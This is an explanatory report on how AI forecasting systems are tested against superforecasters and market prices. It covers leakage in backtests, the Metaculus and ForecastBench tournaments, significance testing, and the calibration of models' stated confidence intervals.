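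Questions with distant deadlines have the opposite bias. Imagine 100 questions from 2023, each asking whether a different country will have a civil war before 2036. If three countries have had one by 2025, a test limited to settled questions contains only those three, and "yes" is right every time. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in a widely used 2024 data set by Danny Halawi and colleagues had resolved early in this way, and they put the share of trivial questions in another benchmark, PROPHET, at 10% or more. Testers can avoid this bias by keeping only questions for which they could have confirmed every possible answer by the test date.

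Some testers avoid old questions by having a language model write new ones from news reports. The news mostly covers things that happened, often in detail that nobody could have thought to ask about beforehand. One generated question was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Paleka and colleagues subjectively estimate that over 90% of the data set containing it is similarly specific. Even weak classifiers correctly answered more than 80% of the data set's yes-or-no questions.

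Training a model on past questions creates another way for answers to leak. If the model learns who won an election and then practises forecasting the primaries that preceded it, it has a large hint. Putting the questions in date order removes the hint, but the model then practises only on the very near future.

### Copied forecasts and lucky guesses

A model can match human forecasters by copying them, even if no answers have leaked. Many test questions come from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price implies a probability. For example, people began betting in May 2023 on whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. A model that has read their bets and arguments can repeat the consensus. Paleka and colleagues therefore suggest giving every system the market price and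 measuring how much each system improves on it.

Backtests over a single period also reward lucky guesses, because one event can affect the answers to many questions. Suppose it is September 2024 and a test has 100 questions about American policy in 2025. Each has an 80% chance of "yes" if the Republicans win the election and 20% if the Democrats do, and each party is equally likely to win. A forecaster who says 50% on every question expects a Brier score of 0.25. Another assumes a Republican win and says 80%, which gives an expected score of 0.16 if the guess is right and 0.52 if it is wrong, an average of 0.34. The second approach is worse on average, but it would have scored better in a backtest on 2025 because the Republicans won. With dozens of models to compare, the best score probably belongs to one whose biases happened to suit the period. Adding more questions about 2025 wouldn't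 help. The tester needs several forecast dates, with different elections and crises after them.

### Early claims of human-level forecasting

The Center for AI Safety's *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* (2024) presented a system built on GPT-4o. On 177 past questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the system had a Brier score of 0.0934, slightly better than the human crowd's 0.0952. The researchers had applied a statistical correction to the system's probabilities but not to the crowd's. Without the correction, the system scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd.

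Halawi tried the system on other questions and could not reproduce the result. He also pointed out that GPT-4o's training cutoff was uncertain. Leakage may not have been the main cause, since a difference of 0.0018 on 177 questions could easily be due to chance. Either way, the word "superhuman" was premature. In live contests on Metaculus that season, professional forecasters were significantly more accurate than a team of bots, although Wilson (2026) found in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the gap had almost closed two years later.

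### The AIA Forecaster

The most careful retrospective claim so far comes from the investment firm Bridgewater. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe a system in which ten copies of a language model search the news separately and each produce a probability. A supervising model looks for disagreements, runs further searches to settle them, and changes the average only when it is highly confident. Because language models tend to stay too close to 50%, a last step moves the probability $p$ towards 0 or 1:

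$$\log\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}=\sqrt{3}\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A forecast of 70% becomes 81%, while a forecast of 50% does not change. The researchers took the factor $\sqrt{3}$ from earlier work instead of fitting it to their test questions.

They tested the system on a July 2024 set of questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that also collected forecasts from superforecasters, people selected for their top records in past tournaments. A second test used 322 actively traded prediction markets from spring 2025, with forecasts for each market on five dates. The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better.

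| Forecaster | ForecastBench, 498 questions | Active markets, 1,610 forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Public, median | 0.1451 | not tested |
| Superforecasters, median | 0.1110 | not tested |
| Market price | not available for all | 0.1106 |
| OpenAI's o3 model | 0.1221 | 0.1324 |
| AIA Forecaster | 0.1076 | 0.1258 |

The system was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters but less accurate than the active markets. A plain average of the ten forecasts scored 0.1140 on ForecastBench, slightly worse than the superforecasters, and the final correction improved that to 0.1076. Unlike the Center for AI Safety, Alur and colleagues also applied the correction to the human forecasts, and the system still scored better even with the correction factor that helped the superforecasters most.

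To look for leakage, they had another language model read the search results and flag any that revealed later events. They checked 502 cases by hand and found that the model had caught 16 leaks, missed 9 and raised 65 false alarms. They estimate that about 1.65% of all search results contained leaked information.

Even a low leak rate per result can affect many questions, because a forecaster reads many results for each one. If an agent reads 20 results and leaks occur independently, it has a 28% chance of seeing at least one leak. Real leaks probably cluster on certain questions, which would make the share of affected questions smaller. Many leaks may also be too minor to reveal the answer.

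Alur and colleagues therefore measured the effect on the score. Removing everything the detector had flagged changed the Brier score from 0.1159 to 0.1161 (these figures leave out the supervisor and the final correction). Replacing the forecast with 50% on every question with at least five flags gave a score of 0.1166. These results are reassuring, but neither check covers leaks that the detector missed, and it missed 9 of the 25 found by hand. The system's lead over the superforecasters was only 0.0034. With the scores assumed at the start of this section, leaked answers to about 15 of the 498 questions would be enough to produce that lead. It is therefore much safer to claim that the system was close to the superforecasters than that it was better.

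A live test in August 2025 avoided the problem of leaked answers. On 64 markets that closed within days, the system scored 0.1002 and the market price 0.1111, a difference too small to distinguish from luck. Without search, the system scored 0.3609, worse than answering 50% every time. A version without search had scored 0.1230 in the ForecastBench backtest. The questions were different, but the age of the model's knowledge may explain much of the gap. OpenAI lists o3's knowledge cutoff as May 2024, about two months before the ForecastBench questions and more than a year before the live ones. Even if no answers leak, a backtest set just after a model's cutoff can therefore overstate its accuracy in real use, when its knowledge will be older.

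Other researchers have tried to prevent leaks instead of detecting them. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a small model trained on questions written from news reports. Both the questions and the search results came from a stored archive of articles, which no website owner could update later. The researchers kept events from May to August 2025 for the final test. An archive prevents the kind of leak that gave Alur and colleagues the most trouble, but it doesn't remove the bias towards events that made the news.

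### The Financial Times test on interest rates

In July 2026 the *Financial Times* compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. The fullest public account is *Not So Fast* by Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result. The newspaper tested the AI system on past decisions from November 2024 onwards, with controls on the model's knowledge cutoff, and the system did as well as the market. Tim Harford, a columnist at the newspaper, also reports in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026) that AI does no better or worse than the market on rate decisions.

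Matching the market is less impressive if the system can look up the market's forecast. According to Good Judgment, the system's explanation for the April 2026 meeting said it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". A week before the September 2025 meeting, it had started from CME FedWatch, which derives probabilities from futures prices, and the prediction market Polymarket. The *Financial Times* concluded that the system could not yet recognise where the market was wrong. Someone who already follows futures prices would gain little from it.

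The superforecasters did better in September 2025. They put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI system fell below 90% before moving closer to the market. The Fed cut rates, but one success is weak evidence. If the true chance was 92%, a forecaster claiming certainty would still be right 92% of the time, and each time would beat a market forecast of 92% by only 0.0064 in Brier score. Good Judgment's *Alternative data* cites a longer and more persuasive record, an earlier *Financial Times* analysis in which superforecasters were 30% more accurate than futures markets in 2024–2025.

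Even that record covers few decisions, because the Fed normally meets eight times a year. The AI test could have included only about 14 meetings by July 2026, and the outcome of many was hardly in doubt. The AI system was also tested on past decisions, whereas the superforecasters made their forecasts in advance. The test provides no evidence that the system could beat the market, but it is too small to rule out a modest advantage or disadvantage.

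A better test would run the system twice, once with market prices and once without, and check whether averaging its independent forecast with the price improves on the price alone. Alur and colleagues did something similar with their active markets. Their AI system was less accurate than the market, but the best mixture, with a weight of 67% on the price and 33% on the system, improved the score on markets left out of the fitting from 0.111 for the price alone to 0.106.

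### What a clean backtest can establish

A backtest's great advantage is that it can include many questions. Suppose the difference between two forecasters' Brier scores varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.15. With 64 independent questions, the margin of error for the average difference is about ±0.037, more than three times the gap between the AIA Forecaster and the market in the live test. With 1,600 questions, it falls to about ±0.007, but a live test of that size might take a year.

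Comparisons between versions of one system are the most trustworthy, provided that leakage affects both versions equally. Averaging ten of the AIA system's forecasts improved the score from 0.1182 for a single forecast to 0.1140. All ten came from the same model with the same search tools, so leaked answers are unlikely to explain much of the gain, and averaging also helped in the M competitions. The gain from adding search is less certain, because search can also return pages published after the forecast date. The live test, where search made an even larger difference, is better evidence for that gain.

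Flaws in tests on past data can distort rankings of different systems, though not always. Paleka and colleagues point out that a trivially easy question may not change a ranking if every system gets it right. But a system with a later training cutoff or a less strict search filter than another would gain more from the same flaws. A developer who tries fifty versions on the same questions will also tend to pick a lucky one, so the final comparison needs questions that nobody used during development.

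A disappointing backtest is often more informative than a good one. Leaked answers usually help a system, so one that loses to a simple baseline even with that help will probably lose without it. For the same reason, the AIA Forecaster's loss to active markets is more convincing than its tie with the superforecasters. A buyer can use backtests to reject weak systems cheaply, then have the remaining systems record forecasts on the buyer's own questions for a few months.

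## Live tournaments of AI systems against human forecasters and market prices

Live tests avoid leaked answers by asking language models about events that have not happened yet, and two organisations now run them throughout the year. The forecasting site Metaculus compares professional forecasters with bots that use language models to answer the same questions without human help. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters and prediction-market prices.

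Superforecasters got their name from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency serving the US intelligence community, held from 2011 to 2015. University teams forecast hundreds of geopolitical events, such as whether a country would leave the eurozone by a given date. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers. After the first year it picked roughly the top 2%, called them superforecasters and had them work in teams. As a group they stayed well ahead in the second year, whereas most would have fallen back to the average if their records had been luck. The company Good Judgment grew out of this project.

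### How FutureEval works

Metaculus runs a series of bot tournaments called FutureEval. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver that quarter. *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that a new question opened every two hours, day and night, and closed after 90 minutes. This left bot makers little time to step in.

Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus calls Pros, also answered a random third of the questions. Metaculus chooses them for their accuracy on the site and for explaining their reasoning clearly. They had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots had their 90 minutes at the end of those three days, so both sides could use nearly the same news. The bots couldn't see the Pros' forecasts, so they couldn't copy them.

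According to its maker, the winning bot, GreeneiBot2, queries several news and search services in parallel, then prompts language models for forecasts and combines the results of several runs. Metaculus doesn't say that this method explains the bot's success. Hobbyists built seven of the ten best bots.

For the main comparison, Metaculus combines the ten best bots into a team. It picks them by their scores on the questions that the Pros did not answer. If it picked them on the shared questions, the team would include bots that had simply been lucky there, like the top entries in M5. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' probabilities. The bot team's head-to-head score on a question is then

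$$H=100\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{Pros}}}$$

where each $p$ is the probability that a team gave to what actually happened. Suppose the Pros give an event 80% and the bots give it 72%. If it happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.72/0.80) = −10.5. If it doesn't, they score 100 × ln(0.28/0.20) = +33.6. The more cautious team loses a little on most such questions and gains a lot on the rest. In spring the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger, so the averages were close.

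Large misses strongly affect this score. If the bots give 2% to something that happens and the Pros give it 20%, the bots score −230 on that question, which lowers their average over 99 questions by 2.3 points.

### Six seasons of results

The table shows the bot team's average score against the Pros for each season in which they were compared. A score of zero means equal accuracy. The 95% confidence interval is a range of true averages reasonably compatible with the results.

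| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

Wilson reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer result, meaning two equally good teams would differ by at least this much 93.5% of the time. The summer interval in the table is an estimate based on that p-value and the average, assuming about 100 questions.

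On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 means that the bots typically gave about 18% less probability than the Pros to the actual outcome, and a score of −0.26 means about 0.3% less. The Pros won every season, but their lead became much smaller between mid-2025 and spring 2026. The further change from spring to summer could easily be due to chance (p = 0.784).

Both the language models and the software around them seem to have contributed to the bots' results. Metaculus enters its own bots, which use the same short prompt with different models. One of these finished first in early 2025 and another finished second of 96 in the following quarter, but the best of them came 14th of 134 in autumn 2025 and 18th of 173 in spring 2026. The models in these simple bots had improved too, so their falling rank suggests that other bot makers were getting better forecasts from similar models. Metaculus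 also ran eight models in two versions each, one of which spent longer reasoning. The longer-reasoning version did better in all eight pairs, which would happen by chance once in 256 trials if the eight comparisons were independent.

In the spring results, the bot team averaged −2.5 on yes-or-no questions, −5.0 on multiple-choice questions and +3.5 on numeric ones, although there were few questions of each type. Some of the bots' strength on numeric questions may have come from how forecasts are entered rather than from better forecasting. When the answer has to be a whole number, such as a count of aircraft deliveries, a program can put all its probability on whole numbers, which people who draw their forecasts on a screen can't easily do. Metaculus changes the format of such questions when it notices the problem.

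Nine of the ten Pros individually beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer. But each Pro could read the other nine Pros' forecasts while the bots worked separately, so this ranking probably favours the Pros more than the team comparison does.

### Ten bots did better than 274

In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, far worse than the −0.26 of the top ten. In spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51, while teams of two to ten bots scored about −2. Scores fell as teams grew beyond ten, then levelled off at about 50 members.

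Averaging forecasts helps when they are similarly accurate and have different errors, as in the M competitions. Most of the 274 bots were much weaker than the top ten, and a median gives weak and strong bots equal weight. Many bots also rely on the same few language models and news services, so they probably share errors. A user who wants to combine AI forecasts should therefore start with a handful of systems that have good records on other questions.

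None of the top ten bots in spring was clearly better than the rest, which makes it harder to choose a single system to buy. Their average scores ranged from 13.2 to 18.9 on a scale that compares each bot with all the others, with confidence intervals about 8.5 points wide.

### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal contest open to both people and bots. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and a system from the company Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) gives interim standings for the summer Cup. On 20 August, a bot called laertes was leading with 661 points to the best human's 621, and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, a forecaster who has been working with Preseen, compares the Cup results to an exhibition match. Metaculus lists the autumn Cup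 as running until 1 January 2027.

Cup rankings can make a bot look better than it is, because many people answer only a few questions. In the spring Cup, one of Metaculus's own simple bots came 33rd out of 1,130, in the top 3%. But *AI forecasting in 2026* points out that it also came 33rd among the 54 forecasters who answered more than three quarters of the questions, so most of that group beat it.

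### ForecastBench and its difficulty adjustment

Each round of ForecastBench has 500 questions. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from templates and regularly updated data, such as economic statistics, share prices and records of armed conflict. A typical one might be whether an interest rate will be higher on a certain date than it is today. The other half are market questions from four forecasting platforms, including Polymarket and Metaculus. For each market question, forecasters see the price (or the crowd's forecast, on platforms without trading) as it stood ten days before their forecasts are due.

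ForecastBench compares AI systems with the median forecasts of 39 superforecasters, who answered one set of questions on 21 July 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* acknowledges that the newest AI systems have answered none of the same questions. The benchmark therefore has to adjust their scores for question difficulty.

For market questions, the adjustment subtracts the market's own Brier score on the day the forecasts were due:

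$$A=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[(p_i-o_i)^2-(m_i-o_i)^2\right]$$

Here $p_i$ is the forecast, $m_i$ the market price and $o_i$ the outcome. A negative score means the forecast was more accurate than the market price. If the price is 30% and the forecast is 20%, the adjusted score is 0.04 − 0.09 = −0.05 if the event doesn't happen, and 0.64 − 0.49 = +0.15 if it does.

Dataset questions have no market price, so the benchmark estimates their difficulty from other forecasters' scores. If models that answered both an old and a new set score 0.03 worse on the new one, the benchmark treats the new set as 0.03 harder. But it excludes models from this estimate once they are more than a year past their training cutoff. Comparing 2024 scores with 2026 scores therefore depends on a chain of several generations of models, and errors can build up with each link.

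In the institute's simulations, rankings based on adjusted scores had a correlation of 0.91 with the forecasters' true ranking, compared with 0.64 for plain Brier scores. The adjustment is worth making, but less reliable than having people and machines answer the same questions.

### The July 2026 finding

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information on each, and collects forecasts from several language models. Another model then reviews their reasoning and produces the final forecast.

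The institute tested whether each system was as accurate as the superforecasters overall. The one-sided p-value was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI system had done before. On an early leaderboard that covers only dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters.

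In an earlier update, when the superforecasters led by 0.017 Brier points, the institute projected parity for November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027. The July result fell within that interval but came sooner than most people had expected. In a survey the institute published in February, the median superforecaster thought AI would beat the benchmark by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. None of the July results yet shows AI reliably beating the benchmark.

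In its announcement, the institute cautioned that its comparison with the 2024 forecasts grows less reliable over time, that the results may change as more questions resolve, and that many of the confidence intervals overlap substantially. It considered the evidence more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

### Objections to the human baseline

Good Judgment replied a week later that the human score came from a single day in 2024, two years earlier, while AI systems keep improving and can enter again and again. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and had little chance to update their forecasts. Good Judgment points to randomised trials in which teams consistently beat individuals. The company has an interest in selling team forecasts, but the evidence doesn't depend on it because the trials were part of the IARPA tournament.

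A reader of Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* made the opposite complaint, that the benchmark compared a single model with the median of a crowd, which benefits from combining many forecasts. That objection is weaker now that the leading entries also combine several models.

FutureEval is the best reply to Good Judgment. Its Pros make new forecasts each season, have three days to answer and discuss their answers, yet the bots scored close to them in both 2026 seasons. In July, Good Judgment cited Metaculus's statement that the Pros had won every contest "by a large margin". That statement fits most earlier seasons but not the spring and summer results.

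Good Judgment's complaint about ForecastBench's questions is harder to answer. It cites two market questions, whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A system can make good progress on either using sports or climate databases, whereas Good Judgment's clients more often ask about new geopolitical situations with little data. FutureEval covers politics and geopolitics, but its questions resolve within months, so neither tournament provides much evidence about forecasts several years ahead.

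The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, along with questions that ask for quantiles. A new human score would remove most of the uncertainty that comes from comparing different questions. Good Judgment expects that score to become outdated too, and would prefer a continuous contest with updated forecasts and questions from real decision-makers.

### The market price as a baseline

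On market questions, the natural baseline is the market price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated how well a forecaster would do on ForecastBench by only copying that price. Dominus is a pseudonym, but the data and code are public, so others can check the results.

ForecastBench converts the adjusted score $A$ into an index on which higher is better:

$$\text{Brier Index}=100\left(1-\sqrt{A+C}\right)$$

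where $C$ is the market's average Brier score over the whole pool of questions, 0.077 in August 2026. The table shows where different forecasters stood on market questions that month.

| Forecaster | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| Always saying 50% | 50 |
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| ForecastBench's own test models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price shown to forecasters | 70.9 |
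| Copying the price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters, 2024 | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's best entry | 76.6 |

The institute's test models did barely better than a coin toss when they weren't shown the market price. They improved greatly when they were shown it, but still did worse than if they had just repeated it. Unlike many of the competing systems, these models had no tools to search for news.

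Comparing index scores from different dates can be misleading. The superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their two-year-old forecasts hadn't changed. The market's average error $C$ had risen by 37% as new questions entered the pool, which lowered everyone's index.

Good Judgment suspects that leading systems mostly copy market prices. It cites an earlier finding by the institute that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. Dominus found that 67% of one anonymous leading entry's forecasts were within half a percentage point of a market price. Copying may not explain all of that agreement, because about half the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, and two independent forecasters would often agree closely on those.

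The superforecasters also saw and used the market prices. One wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right. Since both the people and the AI systems had the prices, seeing them doesn't make the comparison unfair, but it does make both look more skilful than they would without them.

### How 527 entries compare with the price

Dominus then tested 527 forecasters, nearly all of them AI systems, that had at least 50 resolved market questions. Dominus resampled each forecaster's questions 2,000 times to estimate how much its adjusted score could vary by chance. After correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the market price and none was significantly better.

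The correction is necessary because some entries on a large leaderboard will do well by luck. If all 527 forecasters were exactly as good as the price, and each had a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better by luck, about 13 would do so. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that a superforecaster in the institute's survey made the same point about AI systems that enter repeatedly.

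Dominus used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5%:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the p-value in position $k$ with $0.05\times k/527$.
3. Find the last position where the p-value is below this limit, and accept that result and all those before it.

To pass alone, an entry would need a p-value below 0.05/527, or about 0.0001. The p-values for Cassi (0.004), the superforecasters (0.017) and the next entry (0.035) were all too high.

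FutureEval's survey of bot makers shows the same effect on a smaller scale. Metaculus tested whether each of 33 bot features was linked to performance, and four had p-values below 0.05. Chance alone would produce one or two, and none of the four remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

Dominus describes the 442 entries as worse than the price they were shown, but the adjusted score uses the price on the due date, which is ten days newer. On questions where both prices are known, the newer one was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0767 compared with 0.0843 for the older one. The older price would therefore be easier to beat, and some of the 442 entries may be no worse than it. A simpler comparison of index values, without significance tests, found 204 of 273 leaderboard entries at or below the older price and 239 at or below the newer one. For a user, the newer price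 is the right baseline because it is available when the forecast arrives.

Dominus also argues that Cassi and the superforecasters should be tested without the correction, because other people had already singled them out. Both beat the market on that test, Cassi with an adjusted score of −0.0220 (95% interval −0.0403 to −0.0055) and the superforecasters with −0.0173 (−0.0354 to −0.0016).

This argument is sound for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human comparison from the start, but their result is modest evidence because it rests on 57 questions from one day. The argument is much weaker for Cassi. The institute named Cassi because it ranked first, largely on the same questions that Dominus used to test it. About 90 entries were not clearly worse than the market. If none of the 90 had any real advantage and their results were independent, the best would still have about a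 30% chance of reaching a p-value of 0.004. Cassi's record on questions that resolve after July would be a fairer test.

### How parity and failure to beat the price fit together

The institute compared AI systems with people, and Dominus compared both with the market. The results are consistent, because two forecasters can perform equally well without either beating the market, as would happen if both always copied the market price.

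On market questions, Cassi and the superforecasters are only 0.0047 apart, too little for a test to detect a difference. Each differs from the market by about 0.02, but a gap of that size is not strong enough evidence of a real difference when the forecaster was picked from 527. Matching superforecasters would be impressive on questions without a market. Where there is an active market, people also find it hard to improve on the price.

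A forecast that is less accurate than the market price can still be useful, because it may contain information the market lacks. In one such case, Alur and colleagues found that combining the AI forecast with the market price did better than the price alone. But *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from the forecasting company Vaticinus, found almost no such gain from leading models over 25 rounds of ForecastBench, although superforecasters did add information in their one round. The two studies' results may differ because Alur and colleagues built their system around extensive news searches, or because of the markets each study used.

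A system that starts from the market price can also repeat the market's mistakes. Good Judgment cites Silicon Valley Bank's collapse in 2023, when futures prices swung towards an end to the Federal Reserve's interest rate rises. Superforecasters barely changed their forecasts, and they were right. This is one case from a company describing its own successes, but users can check whether an AI system's forecasts followed the market on days when prices moved sharply and then reversed.

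Forecasters have more room to improve on the market price when the market is uncertain. If the price is 97% and the event happens, even a perfect forecast beats the price by only 0.0009. At a price of 50%, it would beat the price by 0.25. Dominus found that the average forecaster did best relative to the market on questions with prices near 50%. A buyer could test a system on those questions separately, so that hundreds of nearly settled ones don't hide the difference between the system's performance and the market's.

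### "Not significantly different" does not mean "equal"

A test that finds no significant difference may be too small to detect one, so it does not establish parity. In the last quarter of 2024, the bot team's score of −8.9 was not significantly different from zero, because its confidence interval ran up to 1.0. In the next two quarters, the bots lost clearly, by about 18 and 20 points.

The confidence intervals are more informative than the p-values. The spring 2026 interval, −4.9 to 2.4, rules out a gap like the one in 2025 but is compatible with a real lead of several points for the Pros or a smaller one for the bots. The summer interval is wider, at roughly −6.6 to 6.1, so it rules out less, even though the much higher p-value could be mistaken for stronger evidence of equality. (Metaculus gave a one-sided p-value of 0.247 for spring, or about 0.49 on the two-sided basis it used for summer.)

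Anyone who claims that two forecasters are equal for practical purposes has to choose in advance the largest difference that wouldn't matter. If that is 5 points, the spring interval barely fits between −5 and 5, and the summer interval doesn't fit. Pooling the two seasons, with more weight on the more precise one, gives an average of −1.0 and an interval of about −4.1 to 2.1. This assumes that the true gap was the same in both seasons, even though the bots and questions changed.

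The ForecastBench comparison is less precise. If the two sets of market questions are treated as independent, Cassi's lead of 0.0047 over the superforecasters has a 95% interval from about 0.020 behind them to 0.029 ahead. The superforecasters beat the market by 0.017, so Cassi could be anything from slightly worse than the market to far better than the superforecasters. The lower part of that range is more plausible than the interval implies, because Cassi was chosen as the top entry.

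More questions would help, but a small gap takes a very large number of them to detect. In spring 2026, the head-to-head scores varied from question to question with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of about 18.2 points. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of $d$ points at the usual 5% level, the organisers need about

$$n=\left(\frac{2.8\,\sigma}{d}\right)^2$$

questions. With 99 questions, they can expect to detect a gap of about 5 points. A gap of 1 point would take about 2,600 questions, or 26 seasons at the current rate, and the bots would have changed many times by then.

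## Tests of the confidence that language models state

A tournament score shows how accurate a system was on average over hundreds of questions. Someone who asks a language model a single question and gets "80%" needs to know whether events the model rates at 80% happen about 80% of the time. This depends on the model, the type of question and how the user obtained the number.

### Three ways to get a number

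The simplest way to get a language model to express its confidence is to ask. The model writes "70%" or "between 10 and 15 million" in its answer, just as it writes any other text. Most forecasting tests use this method because it works with every model.

Testers can also calculate a forecast from the model's token probabilities. Before a language model writes each token (a word or part of a word), it calculates a probability for every possible next token. A tester can ask for a one-word answer and compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no". If "yes" has 0.56 and "no" has 0.24, with the rest spread over other tokens, the forecast is 0.56/(0.56 + 0.24) = 70%. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, obtained forecasts this way from a model they had trained for the purpose. Without such training, the number measures how likely the model is to write "yes",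 which may differ from the chance of the event. Some companies also hide these probabilities, as OpenAI does for GPT-5.1.

The third way is to ask the same question many times and measure agreement. If a model names the same election winner in eight runs out of ten, its measured confidence is 80%. But a model with slightly more evidence for one candidate may name that candidate every time, even if the race is close. Agreement also depends on the software around the model. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) tested a program that makes the model keep a written summary of its evidence and its current probability. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the program reduced the typical spread between runs on market questions from 9.4 percentage points to 3.0. The forecasts also became more accurate, though the events were no more predictable.

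### Why calibration on facts may not carry over

Factual questions are convenient for testing confidence because the answers are already known. For a question about the capital of Australia, the only uncertainty is whether the model has learned the answer. Models usually recall widely discussed facts correctly, so a model can be well calibrated by stating high confidence on familiar topics and low confidence on obscure ones.

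That habit could be harmful in forecasting. A close presidential election is very widely discussed, but its outcome is still uncertain. *Introducing FOReCAst* (2025) similarly distinguishes retrieving existing knowledge from predicting an outcome with incomplete information. A good record on trivia questions is therefore weak evidence about a model's election forecasts.

Models can also be badly calibrated on facts, especially when they have to estimate a quantity. In *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025), several models gave 99% intervals for questions that needed rough numerical estimates. On average, the intervals contained the true answer only 65% of the time. If the errors followed a normal distribution, the intervals would have to be about 2.8 times as wide to reach 99%. Epstein and colleagues suggest that the models behave as if they ignored the unlikely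 values at either end of the distribution.

### QuantSightBench

*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested the intervals that language models give for future quantities. A program wrote 1,000 questions from news articles, with answers dated between September 2025 and January 2026. About a quarter are about business, finance and technology, and the rest cover politics, transport, sport, health and other subjects. One question is about the size of the shortfall in the world's silver supply in 2025, which was 117.6 million ounces.

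In the main test, 11 models gave a 90% interval for each question. They could search about 320,000 news articles from January to August 2025, as often as they chose. None reached 90% coverage. The table shows eight of the 11 models.

| Model | Outcomes inside the 90% intervals | Misses, compared with the stated 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% | 2.1 times as many |
| Grok 4 | 76.4% | 2.4 times |
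| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% | 2.5 times |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.6% | 2.5 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6% | 2.6 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.0% | 3.2 times |
| GLM-4.7 | 62.7% | 3.7 times |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 61.5% | 3.9 times |

With 1,000 questions, the margin of error is about 2.5 to 3 points, so chance can't explain the shortfall. If errors were normally distributed, Gemini's intervals would need to be about 1.3 times as wide to reach 90%, and DeepSeek's about 1.9 times.

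Qin and Andriushchenko also gave GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro some background information instead of a search tool and asked them for 80%, 90% and 95% intervals. The intervals were too narrow at all three levels, and the shortfall in coverage was largest at the 95% level. The 90% intervals contained the true value 76% to 78% of the time for GPT-5.1, 65% to 73% for Opus 4.5 and 63% to 65% for Gemini 3 Pro, depending on how much reasoning the model did. More reasoning helped Opus most and made little difference to GPT-5.1.

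Coverage was lowest for large numbers. Most models' intervals contained more than 80% of answers between 1 and 10, but fewer than 65% of answers above 100,000. Coverage also fell from about 86% when a model searched once to 65% when it searched five times, probably because models searched more on harder questions. GPT-5.4's coverage fell from 75% to 68% when the prompt asked for an interval without giving a confidence level.

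The benchmark applies the Winkler score to the logarithms of the numbers so that it can compare questions on different scales. An interval from 100 to 200 has a width of ln(200/100) = 0.69, which is its score if the outcome is 150. If the outcome is 400, a penalty of 20 × ln(400/200) = 13.9 brings the score to 14.6. Lower scores are better, so Opus 4.6, with an average of 7.00, did better than GPT-5.4, with 7.32, despite slightly lower coverage.

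The questions have flaws, though these probably don't change the conclusion. One sample question asks how much climate finance rich countries agreed to provide each year by 2035, but governments had already settled on $300 billion in November 2024. A model with a search tool should find such questions easy, so they would tend to raise coverage. Automatically written questions can also have wrong or ambiguous answers, which would lower coverage. But even if 5% of the recorded answers were wrong and every interval missed them, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would still have 85.5% coverage, well above the best model's 79.1%.

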